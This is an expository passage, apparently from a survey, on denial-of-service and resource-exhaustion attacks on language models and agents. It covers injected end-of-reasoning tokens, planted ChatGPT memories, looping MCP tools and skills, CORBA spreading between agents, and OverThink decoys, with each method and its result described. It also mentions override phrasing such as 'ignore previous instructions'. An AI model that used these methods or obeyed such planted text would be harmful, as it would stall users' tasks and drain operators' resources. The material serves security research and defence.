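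They also built a 109-token attack in which the token really does come early. The planted text makes the model write the token almost immediately and gives it a vague cryptography problem to work on. The application treats whatever follows the token as the answer, so the model's reasoning goes into the answer field and can fill it to its length limit. The user sees unfinished reasoning instead of an answer.

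Cui and Zuo tried this on 50 questions from each of three standard test sets, using DeepSeek's own service and a version hosted by Volcano Engine. Under the best conditions for the attack, an average of 96 per cent of replies lacked the correct answer. The attack works better when the application sets a low limit on answer length, but it sometimes filled the whole answer even with a limit of 5,000 tokens. The attacker must know which service runs the model, because the two versions recognised different end-of-reasoning tokens.

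Cui and Zuo suggest checking replies for stray special tokens and telling the model in the system prompt to ignore them, but they give no results for either fix. The second is weaker in principle because it relies on the same model to follow the developer's instruction over the planted one.

All these injection results come from DeepSeek-R1, and Yu Cui worked on all three papers. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) suggests that other reasoning models depend on the same kind of token. The researchers disabled the parts of GPT-OSS and Qwen3 most closely tied to ending the reasoning. The more effective of their two methods made Qwen3's reasoning three to four times its normal length and GPT-OSS's about five to fourteen times. In the most extreme case, the model used up its token budget without answering. The attack required tampering with the model itself, so it doesn't show that planted text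 could do the same.

### The "think less" attack

An attacker can also shorten a model's reasoning without stopping its answer. OpenAI researchers describe this "think less" attack in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They found that o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models, generally resisted manipulation better when they reasoned for longer, so an attacker might make a model reason less before trying to manipulate it.

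The researchers combined a prompt that human testers had discovered with 64 examples of the model doing what the attacker wanted, such as answering an arithmetic problem with 42 or with the correct answer plus one. This "think less" attack worked better than an ordinary attack that also used many examples but did not try to shorten the reasoning. The advantage was larger on o1-mini, whose reasoning the attack shortened much more than o1-preview's. The researchers caution that other prompts might work on o1-preview.

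This attack aims to produce a wrong answer, and it belongs in this section only because it cuts the model's reasoning short. The user sees a quick and apparently complete reply. The operator saves money, so an alarm for high spending would not go off. The researchers point out that a monitor could flag unusually short reasoning instead. Such a monitor would need an estimate of how much reasoning a question normally takes, because easy questions also lead to short reasoning.

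### Guardrails that run out of time

A guardrail that is a language model can be vulnerable to availability attacks. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes attacks that make the guardrail generate text until it reaches a time or token limit. The application then has to allow or block the action without the result of the check.

In a test with web agents and a 30-second limit, blocking by default stopped 34 of 55 actions and reduced the number of completed tasks from five of ten to three. Allowing by default kept the agent working, but the agent submitted an unchecked financial transaction. Ten tasks are too few to give a reliable rate, but the test does show that an operator can't solve the problem by changing the default, because one setting causes an outage and the other removes the protection. In another test, several agents shared one guardrail, and those that had read nothing malicious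 waited 113 to 146 seconds behind the one that had.

### Outages that persist across sessions

Most of these failures last for one reply. If the user closes the page or removes the document and starts a new chat, the assistant works again. Long-term memory can make the outage last much longer.

ChatGPT's memory feature saves notes about the user and supplies them to the model in later conversations. The security researcher Johann Rehberger explained in *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, that the feature was on by default and that an attacker might plant notes through connected apps, uploaded documents or web pages. In 2024 he used a planted note to cause a denial of service, which he describes in *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance* on the same blog. A document made ChatGPT save a note saying that the user liked to receive a maintenance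 message in reply to every question. ChatGPT then gave that message whatever the user asked, including in new chats.

The victim has to open the document only once, and deleting it afterwards doesn't help. The user can recover by deleting the note in the memory settings or by turning memory off. ChatGPT displayed a small "Memory updated" notice when it saved the note, but a user who missed it would probably wait for the supposed maintenance to end. The damage is limited to one person's account, whereas a blocker document in a shared collection can affect everyone who asks the question it targets.

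OpenAI classed planted memories as a model safety issue rather than a security issue, according to Rehberger. In 2024 it patched a related attack in which a planted memory kept sending the user's conversations to an outside server. Rehberger, quoted in Futurism, said that the patch stopped the data from leaving but that websites and documents could still create memories.

Later changes made the web route harder. The security company Tenable found that ChatGPT had begun to hand browsing to a separate model, which could not see the user's memories. However, ChatGPT still read that model's output and sometimes reworked it into a reply, so some outside text still reached it. Uploaded files also remained a route. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a later test in which the security company put instructions in a file and got ChatGPT to store them and carry them out before every answer. Radware used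 them to steal data, but such instructions could also prevent the answer. Other products have had the same weakness. OODA Loop's *New hack uses prompt injection to corrupt Gemini’s long-term memory* reports that Rehberger got around Google's defences to plant memories in Gemini.

### Tests of agents that stop early

Most tests of prompt injection against agents measure whether the agent performs the attacker's task. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, also tried to make agents give up. AgentDojo is a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, in which injections arrive through tool results. The researchers compared five texts meant to stop the agent:

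- a plain request to stop;
- swear words;
- a request to solve a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots;
- a request to send an offensive email;
- a warning that the tool's output contained illegal material and could lead to a felony charge.

None of these injections made the agent fail more of the user's tasks than an ordinary injection that gave it a malicious task. GPT-4o failed 31 per cent of the user's tasks without an attack and 50 per cent when the ordinary injection was worded as an urgent message from the user. Three cruder injections, such as an order to ignore previous instructions, left the failure rate at 31 to 33 per cent.

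Without an attack, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 78 per cent of tasks, the most of the ten models. Under attack it completed 51 per cent, the largest drop of any model. Command-R+ completed the fewest tasks without an attack, 25 per cent, and its rate stayed the same under attack. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier.

Some of the lost tasks were impossible to complete. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that AgentDojo sometimes replaces necessary data with the injection. In one case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the injection has overwritten the payment details, so even an agent that ignored the attack would fail. Defences can also lower the completion rate. In one set of the paper's runs, agents under attack completed 61 per cent of tasks with no defence, but only 32 per cent when a detector screened for injections.

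Newer tests don't necessarily measure early stopping. *CARI* (2026), which attacks coding agents through their working environment, has a denial-of-service category but measures it by how many extra tokens the agent uses.

### What a user would notice

Most of these failures are visible, but nearly all have an innocent explanation that comes to mind first.

| Failure | What the user sees | Likely explanation | What could reveal the attack |
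|---|---|---|---|
| End token too early | An empty or clipped reply | A dropped connection | The model ended the reply itself after a few tokens |
| End-of-reasoning token missing | No answer | A server fault | A full record of reasoning beside an empty answer |
| Reasoning spilled into the answer | Rambling text that breaks off | A confused model | A stray special token in the reply |
| "Think less" | A quick answer that may be wrong | An ordinary mistake | Far less reasoning than similar questions take |
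| Guardrail timeout | An action that never happens | A slow service | Timeouts whenever one document is in the context |
| Planted memory | The same notice after every question | A real outage | A saved note the user didn't write |

Repeating the question without the outside content is a simple check for every case except the planted memory. If the fault disappears each time the document is removed and returns when it is restored, the document is probably responsible. Repeating the question with nothing changed is less informative, because a planted document will usually still be there.

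Software that uses an assistant without human supervision may not detect a missing answer. A program that asks a model to list the security flaws in some code could treat an empty reply as an empty list and approve the code. The developer can prevent this by requiring an explicit statement when the review finishes and finds nothing, and by treating a reply with neither flaws nor that statement as an error.

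## Loops and runaway tool calls in agents

A chatbot stops after writing one reply, but an agent decides after each step whether to continue. The model reasons about what to do next, then either writes an answer, which ends the run, or calls another tool and continues from the result. Developers usually limit the steps, tokens or time, but within those limits a run ends only when the model judges that the task is complete.

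Tool results go into the same context as the user's request, so outside text can influence that judgement. There are four main ways to keep an agent going:

- The task never counts as done. A document describes a review procedure whose last stage sends the reader back to the beginning.
- A result calls for a retry. A tool reports that the input was incomplete or that the result has expired, so the agent calls it again.
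- Two steps undo each other. One file requires dates in one format, a checking tool rejects that format, and the agent keeps changing the dates back and forth.
- The source keeps supplying more to read. Every page links to another that supposedly contains the missing detail.

Legitimate web forms also reject bad input, and legitimate long reports run over many pages, so an agent that never retried or went on to the next page would fail at many ordinary tasks.

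### A loop counted by hand

Suppose a user asks an agent when an order will arrive. The model calls a tool that opens the supplier's order page, then reads the date and answers. This takes one tool call and two model calls, one to choose the tool and one to write the answer.

Now suppose the order page describes the date as provisional until the reader has opened a confirmation page. The confirmation page says that the order has changed and that the order page needs reading again. The run then goes like this:

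1. The model asks for the order page, and the tool returns it.
2. The model asks for the confirmation page, and the tool returns it.
3. The model asks for the order page again, and the tool returns the same text as in step 1.
4. The model asks for the confirmation page again, and so on.

If the software allows 20 tool calls, the agent opens each page ten times and the run ends without an answer. It has made 20 tool calls instead of one (an amplification factor of 20) and 20 model calls instead of two (a factor of 10). With the context sizes from the earlier twenty-step example, the model has read 270,000 input tokens instead of 9,000 (a factor of 30).

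An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed could have the confirmation page give a final date on the third visit. The agent would then make six tool calls and seven model calls, and read 49,000 input tokens, about five times the normal amount. The user would get the right date after a slightly longer wait.

### Early experiments

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024) observed in *Breaking Agents* that agents often fail without any attack, and that getting stuck in a loop is one of the most common failures. They tried to make such failures more frequent, an approach they called malfunction amplification.

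Most of the researchers' tests used an emulator, in which a second language model simulates the tools and generates plausible results. The emulator covered 144 test cases and more than 300 tools. The attack added a plain command to the end of the user's request, telling the agent to drop the task and repeat its last action many times. Agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo failed 15.3 per cent of the tasks without the attack and 59.4 per cent with it. A command to carry out an irrelevant action raised the failure rate only to 26.4 per cent. With the looping command, failures rose from 9.1 to 32.1 per cent on GPT-4 and from 10.5 to 88.1 per cent on Claude 2. The researchers relied on the agents' own reports of whether they had completed each task, and checked a random sample by hand.

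A command in the user's own request is a poor test of indirect injection, because the model is supposed to obey the user. Zhang and colleagues also built two working agents, one for Gmail and one for analysing CSV files, a simple format for tables. They compared commands in the user's request with commands in the material that the agents read:

| Attack | Gmail agent, user's request | Gmail agent, incoming email | CSV agent, user's request | CSV agent, file contents |
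|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last action | 90% | 20% | 85% | 0% |
| Carry out an irrelevant action | 75% | 60% | 90% | 0% |

The CSV agent ignored the command wherever the researchers put it, even when the file contained nothing else. They suspect that an agent built for calculation gives little weight to text in its data, whereas an email agent has to act on the content of messages.

Later writers have not always distinguished commands in the user's request from instructions injected through outside content. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents with access to email, chat and files, cites this work as showing that prompt injection can cause endless loops with over 80 per cent success. In the tests on single agents, every rate that high came from a command in the user's request. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi also studied attacks on AI applications in 2024, which they called PromptWare,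 but *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) observes that early promptware research mostly treated the user as the attacker. The evidence from 2024 therefore shows that agents loop easily when the user tells them to, but it provides much less information about whether a stranger's email or file can make them loop.

### Tools that hold back the result

By 2026, researchers had moved from crude commands to tools that make repeated calls look like part of the task. Many agents find and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting them to outside servers. Each server describes its tools, and the model reads these descriptions when choosing one. The server then returns a result after each call.

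Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, assume an attacker who controls the text of one such server. The attacker can't change the model, the agent or the user's request, and leaves the tool's name and final result as they were. The altered description asks for two additional inputs, a stage number and a long list of numbers separated by commas. The exchange then works as follows:

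1. The agent calls the tool with stage 1 and the full list.
2. If the list is complete, the server reports progress and asks for the next stage. If the model has shortened it, the server asks for a correction, and the stage number stays the same.
3. After the last stage, the server returns the result that the user wanted.

Writing the list uses output tokens at every stage. An attack on a single reply can't generate more tokens than the model's limit for one reply, here 16,384, but that limit resets with each tool call. An automated search improved the wording by making small edits, testing them and building on the ones that worked.

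The researchers tested six models on 464 requests from two collections, ToolBench and BFCL. Under attack, the models wrote an average of 57,000 to 90,000 tokens per request, 66 to 658 times as many as normal. This multiple varied mainly because the models' normal token use varied. Mistral Large had the highest multiple because it normally used only 87 tokens, although its 57,255 tokens under attack were the fewest of any model. Between 76 and 96 per cent of attacked requests triggered the long exchange and still ended with the right result. Without the attack, the models completed 84 to 100 per cent of requests.

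The attack also cut the speed of other users' harmless requests on the same machines by about half on average. Graphics processors keep the contexts they are working on in limited memory. Normal requests used less than 1 per cent of that memory most of the time, but attacked requests pushed peak use to between 35 and 74 per cent.

Defences that look for strange or harmful text did badly. The altered tool text was no more unusual than ordinary tool descriptions, and two safety models that read the whole exchange flagged fewer than 3 per cent of cases. Limits on tokens or tool calls capped resource use, but for most models the attack still worked within the limit and used much of the allowance. The tests ran in a simulator, with prepared tool results and tasks that needed only one tool.

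### The same idea in a working agent

*Clawdrain* (Dong, Lu, and co-authors, 2026) tests a similar attack on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that users extend by installing "skills". A skill consists of written instructions for the model, often with an accompanying program, and here the attacker controls both. The malicious skill fetches news headlines, but first requires several rounds of supposed verification, each with a complete list of numbers, which it presents as the news provider's security procedure. Genuine services often require several steps to verify a user, so the model has little basis for refusing.

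The researchers ran the skill with three commercial models at three settings. The light setting required two rounds with a list of 50 numbers, the medium setting three rounds with 1,000, and the heavy setting five rounds with 2,000.

| Model | Input tokens, normal request | Light | Medium | Heavy | Estimated cost, normal and heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 4.3× | 6.9× | 16.4× | 2 cents, 29 cents |
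| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | 2.8× | 2.7× | 2.9× | 0.8 cents, 2.3 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | 4.2× | 3.8× | 5.1× | 19 cents, $1.01 |

The user got the expected result in eight of the nine cases. The exception was Claude at the heavy setting, which used the most tokens and failed.

These factors are far below 658, partly because the models found a shortcut. OpenClaw gives them access to a command line, so they could write a short program to produce the list. At the heavy setting, the five lists contain 10,000 numbers, yet Gemini's total output was only 1,273 tokens. Most of the additional token use came from rereading the growing conversation at each step. The researchers then changed one number in the list at every stage so that the agent couldn't reuse an old list, but DeepSeek read the new number from each reply and updated its program.

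The comparison also depends on the baseline. An OpenClaw agent rereads its standing instructions and the instructions of every enabled skill on each call, so even a simple request uses tens of thousands of input tokens on two of the three models. *Beyond Max Tokens* counts only output tokens, and a simple request needs very few of those. A factor of 5 over a large baseline can therefore add more tokens than a factor of 100 over a small one.

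### Tools that send the agent in circles

The malicious server and the malicious skill both eventually release the result. In *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) studied tools that may never let the agent finish. They wrote 14 tools across three servers and added them to an agent's ordinary tools. Some prompt the agent to repeat a piece of text and call the tool again with a higher count. Others prompt it to cycle through analysis, validation and refinement, or to take on side tasks such as testing unusual cases or comparing alternative methods. Each call looks reasonable, and none of the tools contains complicated code.

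Adding the malicious tools to a general-purpose agent with 100 ordinary tools raised token use by up to 14.6 times. The effect on accuracy depended on the task. On GPQA Diamond, which contains difficult science questions, most models stayed close to their normal accuracy while using 2.5 to 10.8 times as many tokens. On HumanEval, which contains short programming problems, three models fell below 10 per cent accuracy. On problems from a mathematics competition, three models lost at least 33 percentage points. The researchers explain that programming and mathematics involve repeated checking, and each check gives the malicious tools another chance to divert the agent. The agent may then run out of steps or spoil a correct solution while trying to refine it.

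Qwen-Code, a coding assistant in real use, did worse. Average token use rose by a factor of 5.5 with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 142.4 with MiniMax-M2, from 46,000 tokens to 6.5 million. Several runs did not end on their own, and the researchers stopped them after they had used up their budgets without producing an answer. In one of the most extreme cases, GLM-4.6 used 971 times its normal amount on a single problem. The amplification factor for a run like that depends on the limit set. The sample was only seven problems, which all the models could normally solve.

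In most comparisons, token use rose at least as much when the agent had 100 ordinary tools alongside the 14 malicious ones as when it had only the malicious ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that calls to ordinary tools make the repetition harder to recognise by breaking up the pattern. They also tried NoWait, which shortens a model's reasoning by suppressing words that lead it to reconsider. Token use still rose by up to 15.4 times, because NoWait shortens each step but does not stop the loop from adding more.

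### Flaws in the agent's own software

An agent can also run out of memory or disk space. In *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, Luo, Dai and colleagues examined 20 widely used open-source agents and found that 16 of them had previously unknown flaws that can cause this, 36 in total. Fifteen of the flaws had identifiers in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities by publication.

In one case, the agent could download files for tasks such as literature reviews. The developers had limited each download to 30 seconds, which allows about 300 megabytes, and each conversation to a fixed number of turns. But the software never deleted the files, so an attacker could keep opening new conversations and requesting more downloads. A thousand downloads would use about 300 gigabytes, enough to fill the disk of many servers.

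The researchers built a program called AgentDoS to find such flaws. It first searches the agent's code for operations that store data and works out whether the software releases the data after one reply, at the end of the conversation or never. A language model then writes requests that should trigger those operations. AgentDoS sends them, measures how much memory or disk space they use, and revises the more promising ones until the agent stops responding.

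The attacker in this study is an ordinary user typing requests, so there is no amplification factor and no victim's task to complete. An outsider might exploit the same flaw through a web page that instructs an agent to download large files repeatedly, but Luo and colleagues designed their tests around direct requests. Developers can also fix these flaws by deleting old files and limiting total storage, without making the model better at recognising injections.

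### Malicious tools compared with planted text

Most of the large increases come from attackers who control more than a document:

| Work | What the attacker controls | Increase | Does the task still succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Part of the user's request, an email or a file | Measured as failed tasks, not tokens | No, the attack aims to prevent it |
| Zhou and colleagues | The text of one tool server | 66 to 658 times the output tokens | Usually |
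| Dong and Lu | An installed skill and its program | 2.7 to 16.4 times the input tokens | In eight of nine settings |
| Lee and colleagues | 14 tools among many ordinary ones | Up to 142.4 times the tokens, on average | Mostly on science questions, often not on mathematics or programming |
| Luo and colleagues | Requests typed by a user | Memory or disk space runs out | No, the agent stops responding |

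A malicious tool works only if someone installs it or adds it to the agent's list and the agent then chooses it. *A2M* (2026) describes an attack that rewrites a tool's description to make the agent prefer it to benign alternatives, and notes that the agent treats the tool's output as trusted feedback from its environment. Once installed, the tool can affect many tasks, because an agent may call the same skill repeatedly in later work (*Security of OpenClaw Agents*, 2026). An operator can vet tools before installing them, and removing the malicious one ends the attack.

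Anyone who can email an agent's user can try planting text, without getting the user to install anything, and the agent may read it during a task as ordinary as summarising new messages. But an email's content is usually fixed from the start, while a malicious tool can withhold something the agent needs, check whether the agent has complied and adjust its next reply. An instruction to call a tool again also seems more natural coming from that tool than an order to repeat the last action does in an email apparently about something else. These differences probably explain much of the gap between the 20 per cent success rate for looping commands in emails and the much higher rates for malicious tools, although the experiments also used different models.

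A website falls between the two. Its owner can generate a new page for every visit, spread an answer over many pages and remember which ones the agent has opened, without persuading anyone to install anything. Zhang and colleagues put their commands in single emails and files, so their low rates are weak evidence about a site built this way. Attackers can also improve the wording of their commands. *OTora*, a framework for testing agents, automates the search for text that makes an agent call particular tools. It aims to slow the agent down while keeping its answer correct.

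Dong and Lu list prompt injection as one possible way to deliver a malicious tool. Planted text could make the agent write and install a harmful skill, and the attacker would then need the injection to work only once.

### Blocking that spreads between agents

Developers sometimes divide a job among several agents that send each other messages. One may read email, another search files and a third write the reply. Each agent's message becomes part of another agent's context, so an injection can pass from one to the next. Zhang and colleagues described this risk in 2024. Zhou, Li and colleagues then built an attack that keeps spreading indefinitely (*CORBA*, 2025).

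The attack prompt makes an agent repeat the prompt's content in its reply, which the agent sends to its neighbours and reads again on its next turn. Suppose agent A can write to B, and B to C. A passes the message to B and repeats it on its next turn. B then does the same and passes it to C. None of the agents returns to its work, because each turn produces the instruction for the next. The message can eventually reach every agent connected to A, directly or through others.

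The researchers gave the prompt to one randomly chosen agent and measured how many agents became blocked, meaning that they kept producing the same useless reply. They compared CORBA with a simpler attack that tells an agent to repeat its last action 100 times and ask the others to do so too. Both ran in AutoGen and Camel, two open-source systems for building groups of agents. These are the average shares of agents blocked in groups of ten that shared one chat:

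| Model | AutoGen, CORBA | AutoGen, simpler attack | Camel, CORBA | Camel, simpler attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 79% | 52% | 92% | 64% |
| GPT-4 | 66% | 41% | 76% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30% | 31% | 36% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56% | 44% | 54% | 53% |

On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the simpler attack did better than CORBA at every group size, most clearly with five agents in AutoGen, where it blocked 74 per cent and CORBA blocked 22 per cent.

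CORBA had a clearer advantage when each agent could talk only to certain others, in chains, rings, trees, stars or random networks. It blocked between 57 and 98 per cent of the agents, compared with 32 to 82 per cent for the simpler attack. It spread fastest in the star, where one central agent connects all the others, reaching its peak after about four turns. In a separate test with six agents conversing freely, it blocked nearly all of them within 20 turns.

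These experiments show how fast blocking spreads after one agent has accepted the prompt, but not how often a web page or email could infect that first agent. They also count blocked agents, not tokens or money. The message changes little as it spreads, so the software that carries messages between agents could look for repeats. An attacker could try to evade this check by having each agent reword the message, but the rewording might stop it from working.

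### Loops without an attacker

Agents also get stuck by accident. Lee and colleagues saw models enter long loops on hard programming problems without any malicious tools, so they used only problems the models could normally solve. *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025) reports that failed tool calls can make an agent resend its entire history repeatedly until it exceeds the context limit. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* fell into conversational loops, and some harmless requests led them to start background processes with no stopping condition.

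A long series of repeated calls is therefore weak evidence of an attack. An investigator can learn more from the text just before each repetition. In an accidental loop, this is often an error message or a result that the model has misread. In the attacks described above, it is an instruction to call again. Legitimate tools also give such instructions, for instance when a job is still running, so the investigator must also check whether the request serves any purpose. For example, a server does not need a list of the numbers from 1 to 2,000 to verify a customer.

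Calling the tool by hand can help show whether the agent or the tool is at fault. If the tool returns the data after one valid request, the agent was probably misusing it. If it keeps adding stages, or rejects input that meets its stated requirements, the problem is in the tool. Comparing the tool's current description with an earlier version may show when the extra stages appeared.

Loops can be difficult to detect. A program that looks for identical calls would miss the attack in *Beyond Max Tokens*, because the stage number changes with each call. The blog tianpan.co (2026) describes a harder case, in which an agent uses different tools, inputs and documents but keeps returning to the same point in its task. Detecting this requires comparing what the steps mean, which most monitoring software does not do.

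The log must also cover the whole run. In one successful attack on Gemini, Dong and Lu counted nine more model calls and six more tool calls than in a normal run, and measured a delay of 56 seconds. A record of only the final answer would show none of this. The malicious skill also tells the agent to display friendly progress messages, which can hide the repeated calls from a user whose terminal shows only summaries. A scheduled task may show the user nothing while it runs, though the calls remain in the logs and usage records.

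Even a complete log may not show whether someone caused the loop on purpose. If a programming mistake had made the supplier's order page and confirmation page refer to each other, the agent would have made the same 20 calls and received the same text. The website's editing history might show whether someone added the wording deliberately, but the agent's operator normally wouldn't have access to it.

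## Decoy problems that inflate hidden reasoning

A reasoning model can waste as many tokens in a single reply as an agent stuck in a loop. The loop leaves repeated tool calls in a log, but the user never sees the model's reasoning. Kumar and colleagues cause this waste with OverThink, the attack behind the 46-fold increase mentioned earlier. They plant a laborious problem, which they call a decoy, in a page or file. They first published the attack in February 2025 and had extended it to images, coding agents and newer models by August 2026.

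### The objective

Let R(q, z) be the number of reasoning tokens a model generates for a question q and a piece of outside text z. The attacker wants to replace z with a text z* that makes R(q, z*) much larger than R(q, z), while keeping the answer close to the original and free of any trace of the decoy. Because model output is partly random, R varies between runs, so the attacker tries to raise its average.

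Kumar and colleagues start with a type of problem that already makes models reason at length, then improve it. No particular phrase marks a long chain of reasoning, so the attacker can't search for a decoy by measuring how close each reply comes to a chosen phrase, as with optimised blockers. The attacker must be able to edit something the application reads and send test questions to the target model or a similar one.

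### Why small steps cost more than hard problems

To choose a decoy, the researchers gave several types of problem to three reasoning models, o1, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and averaged the reasoning tokens:

| Problem | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|
| Sudoku | 21,080 |
| Markov decision process | 14,932 |
| ARC, a set of abstract pattern puzzles | 11,200 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad, 2024 | 8,923 |
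| SimpleBench, a set of everyday trick questions | 2,030 |

Olympiad problems are too hard for most mathematicians, yet they took fewer than half as many tokens as a Sudoku. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model keeps reasoning as long as it can check its own steps. In a Sudoku, it can test every digit against the row, column and box, and when it finds a conflict, it goes back and changes an earlier guess. In a difficult proof, it may have no way to tell whether an idea will work, so it stops sooner.

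This explanation is plausible but untested, because the researchers did not vary the number of checkable steps while keeping the difficulty constant. The gap also varies by model. Sudoku took 3.3 times as many tokens as the olympiad problems on o1, but only 1.4 times as many on DeepSeek-R1.

Most of the later experiments used a Markov decision process. The model is given a record of the states that something passed through and the reward it collected at each, and has to work out how much reward usually follows from each state. Later rewards count for less. If each step multiplies a reward's value by 0.75, rewards of 4, 8 and 16 in a row are worth 4 + 0.75 × 8 + 0.75² × 16 = 19. Each sum is easy, but a decoy with several records and states requires many sums, and the model can check each one.

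A longer decoy does not always help the attacker. When one version required calculating the same values by several methods, the model wrote that the full calculation would be extremely long, assumed that the results roughly agreed, and continued without completing it.

### Giving the model a reason to solve it

A model tends to ignore a decoy if the planted text only tells it to solve the problem and not reveal the result. Kumar and colleagues therefore make a trivial detail of the answer, such as whether the answer contains a certain word, depend on the result, and add a pretext for this. The pretext has to be believable. In one failed attempt, the user had asked who committed a murder in a story. The model wrote in its reasoning that mathematics was an inappropriate way to determine guilt, and answered from the story alone.

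A decoy can be context-agnostic or context-aware. A context-agnostic decoy comes with a general instruction to solve it before using the rest of the page, so an attacker can paste the same text into thousands of pages. A context-aware decoy is tailored to the page's subject. In an article about Mars landings, for example, the planted passage describes a simulation that supposedly determines the answer to any question about them, and presents solving the decoy as the way to get the simulation's output. Tailoring the decoy takes more work, but a filter that removes it may also remove information the model needs.

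Kumar and colleagues illustrate both kinds of decoy with a question about the year in which the first human landed on Mars. The model used 384 reasoning tokens without an attack, 10,624 with the context-agnostic decoy and 5,888 with the context-aware one. In all three cases, it correctly answered that nobody has landed there. The context-aware decoy also supplied the sentence that the model used as its answer, so the attacker controlled part of the wording as well as increasing the number of reasoning tokens.

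### Searching for costlier decoys

Two decoys of the same type can produce very different amounts of reasoning, and so can two runs of the same decoy. The attacker has to decide how often to retest a promising decoy and how often to try a new one. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. The researchers' search method, ICL-Evolve, handles it as follows:

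1. It gives each starting decoy to the model several times with a dummy question, and averages the logarithm of the token count. The logarithm reduces the influence of an occasional extreme run.
2. It picks a few decoys at random, favouring those with high scores.
3. It shows them to a language model and asks for new ones, each with an estimate of how typical it is. It asks only for unusual decoys, because the model otherwise writes near copies.
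4. It scores the new decoys, adds them to the pool and repeats the process.

The researchers compared decoys with and without this search on 50 questions from FreshQA, a collection of factual questions that they paired with Wikipedia articles:

| Version | GPT-5, reasoning tokens | GPT-5, accuracy | DeepSeek-R1, reasoning tokens | DeepSeek-R1, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 640 | 86% | 550 | 90% |
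| Context-agnostic | 3,600 | 88% | 3,200 | 86% |
| Context-agnostic, with search | 11,900 | 80% | 6,300 | 78% |
| Context-aware | 13,600 | 86% | 6,800 | 82% |
| Context-aware, with search | 15,500 | 86% | 12,800 | 80% |

In these averages, context-agnostic decoys cause the smaller increase for both models, although the paper says elsewhere that they cause the larger one. The paper reports a maximum increase of 27.7 times for GPT-5, which assumes a baseline of 560 tokens. With the table's baseline of 640, the increase is about 24 times.

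The strongest decoys affected some answers. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell by ten percentage points, and its score for keeping to the user's question fell from 100 to 80 per cent because some replies mentioned the decoy. A user who saw a calculation about states and rewards in an answer about Mars might well suspect the source.

### What a 46-fold increase measures

Kumar and colleagues ran the search only in small tests because it was expensive. For a larger comparison, they used an ordinary context-agnostic decoy on nine models, with 100 questions from FreshQA, 100 from SQuAD and 150 from MuSR. SQuAD questions are about short Wikipedia passages. MuSR questions are about longer invented stories, including murder mysteries, and require several steps of reasoning.

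| Model | FreshQA | SQuAD | MuSR murder mysteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 7,150 (13×) | 7,440 (46×) | 7,710 (6×) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3,190 (6×) | 4,450 (20×) | 710 (2×) |
| o3-mini | 2,180 (4×) | 4,900 (35×) | 4,920 (8×) |
| o4-mini | 3,680 (9×) | 3,310 (36×) | 3,710 (10×) |
| GPT-5 | 3,610 (6×) | 2,940 (20×) | 5,770 (6×) |
| Gemini 2.5 | 5,820 (13×) | 6,120 (39×) | 5,680 (5×) |
| Claude 3.7 | 1,710 (5×) | 2,870 (20×) | 1,810 (3×) |
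| Grok | 10,590 (11×) | 11,730 (27×) | 10,900 (11×) |
| Mistral | 3,600 (3×) | 3,490 (13×) | 3,980 (5×) |

The figures are reasoning tokens used under attack. The numbers in brackets are the increases over the same questions without a decoy. o1 used about 7,000 tokens in all three columns, but its increase ranges from 6 to 46 times because it normally used 1,300 tokens for a murder mystery, 570 for a FreshQA question and 160 for a SQuAD question.

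If a question normally takes b reasoning tokens and the decoy adds d, the amplification factor is (b + d) / b, or 1 + d/b. With d at 7,000, this gives 6 for the murder mysteries, 13 for FreshQA and 45 for SQuAD, close to what the researchers measured. For a question that already takes 10,000 tokens, the same decoy would give a factor of only 1.7. An operator therefore can't infer much from the 46-fold increase about how a decoy would affect a demanding task. The number of added tokens is more useful. For o1, planted text of about 330 tokens added roughly 6,400 to 7,300 reasoning tokens.

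The formula assumes that the model solves the decoy whatever the question, but not every model did. On MuSR's murder mysteries, DeepSeek-R1 used only 330 tokens more than usual, so it probably skipped most of the decoy. The researchers count this as greater robustness, though it applied only to MuSR.

Accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others. Claude 3.7 fell from 80 to 66 per cent on the murder mysteries and Grok from 100 to 90 per cent on SQuAD, while o1 rose from 91 to 95 per cent on FreshQA. Each MuSR task had 50 questions, so one answer changes the result by two percentage points. Every model scored at least 93 per cent for keeping to the user's question.

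### Transfer between models and across generations

An attacker can develop a decoy on one model and use it against another, which avoids sending the victim a suspicious series of test questions before the attack. Decoys optimised on o1 increased DeepSeek-R1's reasoning 12-fold, slightly more than the 10.5-fold increase from decoys optimised on DeepSeek-R1 itself. Decoys optimised on DeepSeek-R1 increased o1's reasoning 11.4-fold, but those optimised on the smaller o1-mini increased it only 2.9-fold.

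Kumar and colleagues also conclude that newer models are more vulnerable. Under attack, Claude 3.7 (February 2025) used 1,710 reasoning tokens, and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) used 3,900. For OpenAI, the count rose from 2,180 for o3-mini to 3,610 for GPT-5, about 1.7 times as many, although the paper's text gives the figure as 1.3.

The evidence for a general trend is weak. These figures match the FreshQA results, but on SQuAD the order of the OpenAI models is reversed, with o3-mini using 4,900 tokens and GPT-5 using 2,940. The comparison also starts with o3-mini and leaves out the slightly older o1, which used twice as many tokens as GPT-5 on FreshQA. The researchers report no token count for Fable 5 without an attack, so it may reason for longer about everything. Their results do show that the problem remained after a year and a half of model development.

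### Coding agents

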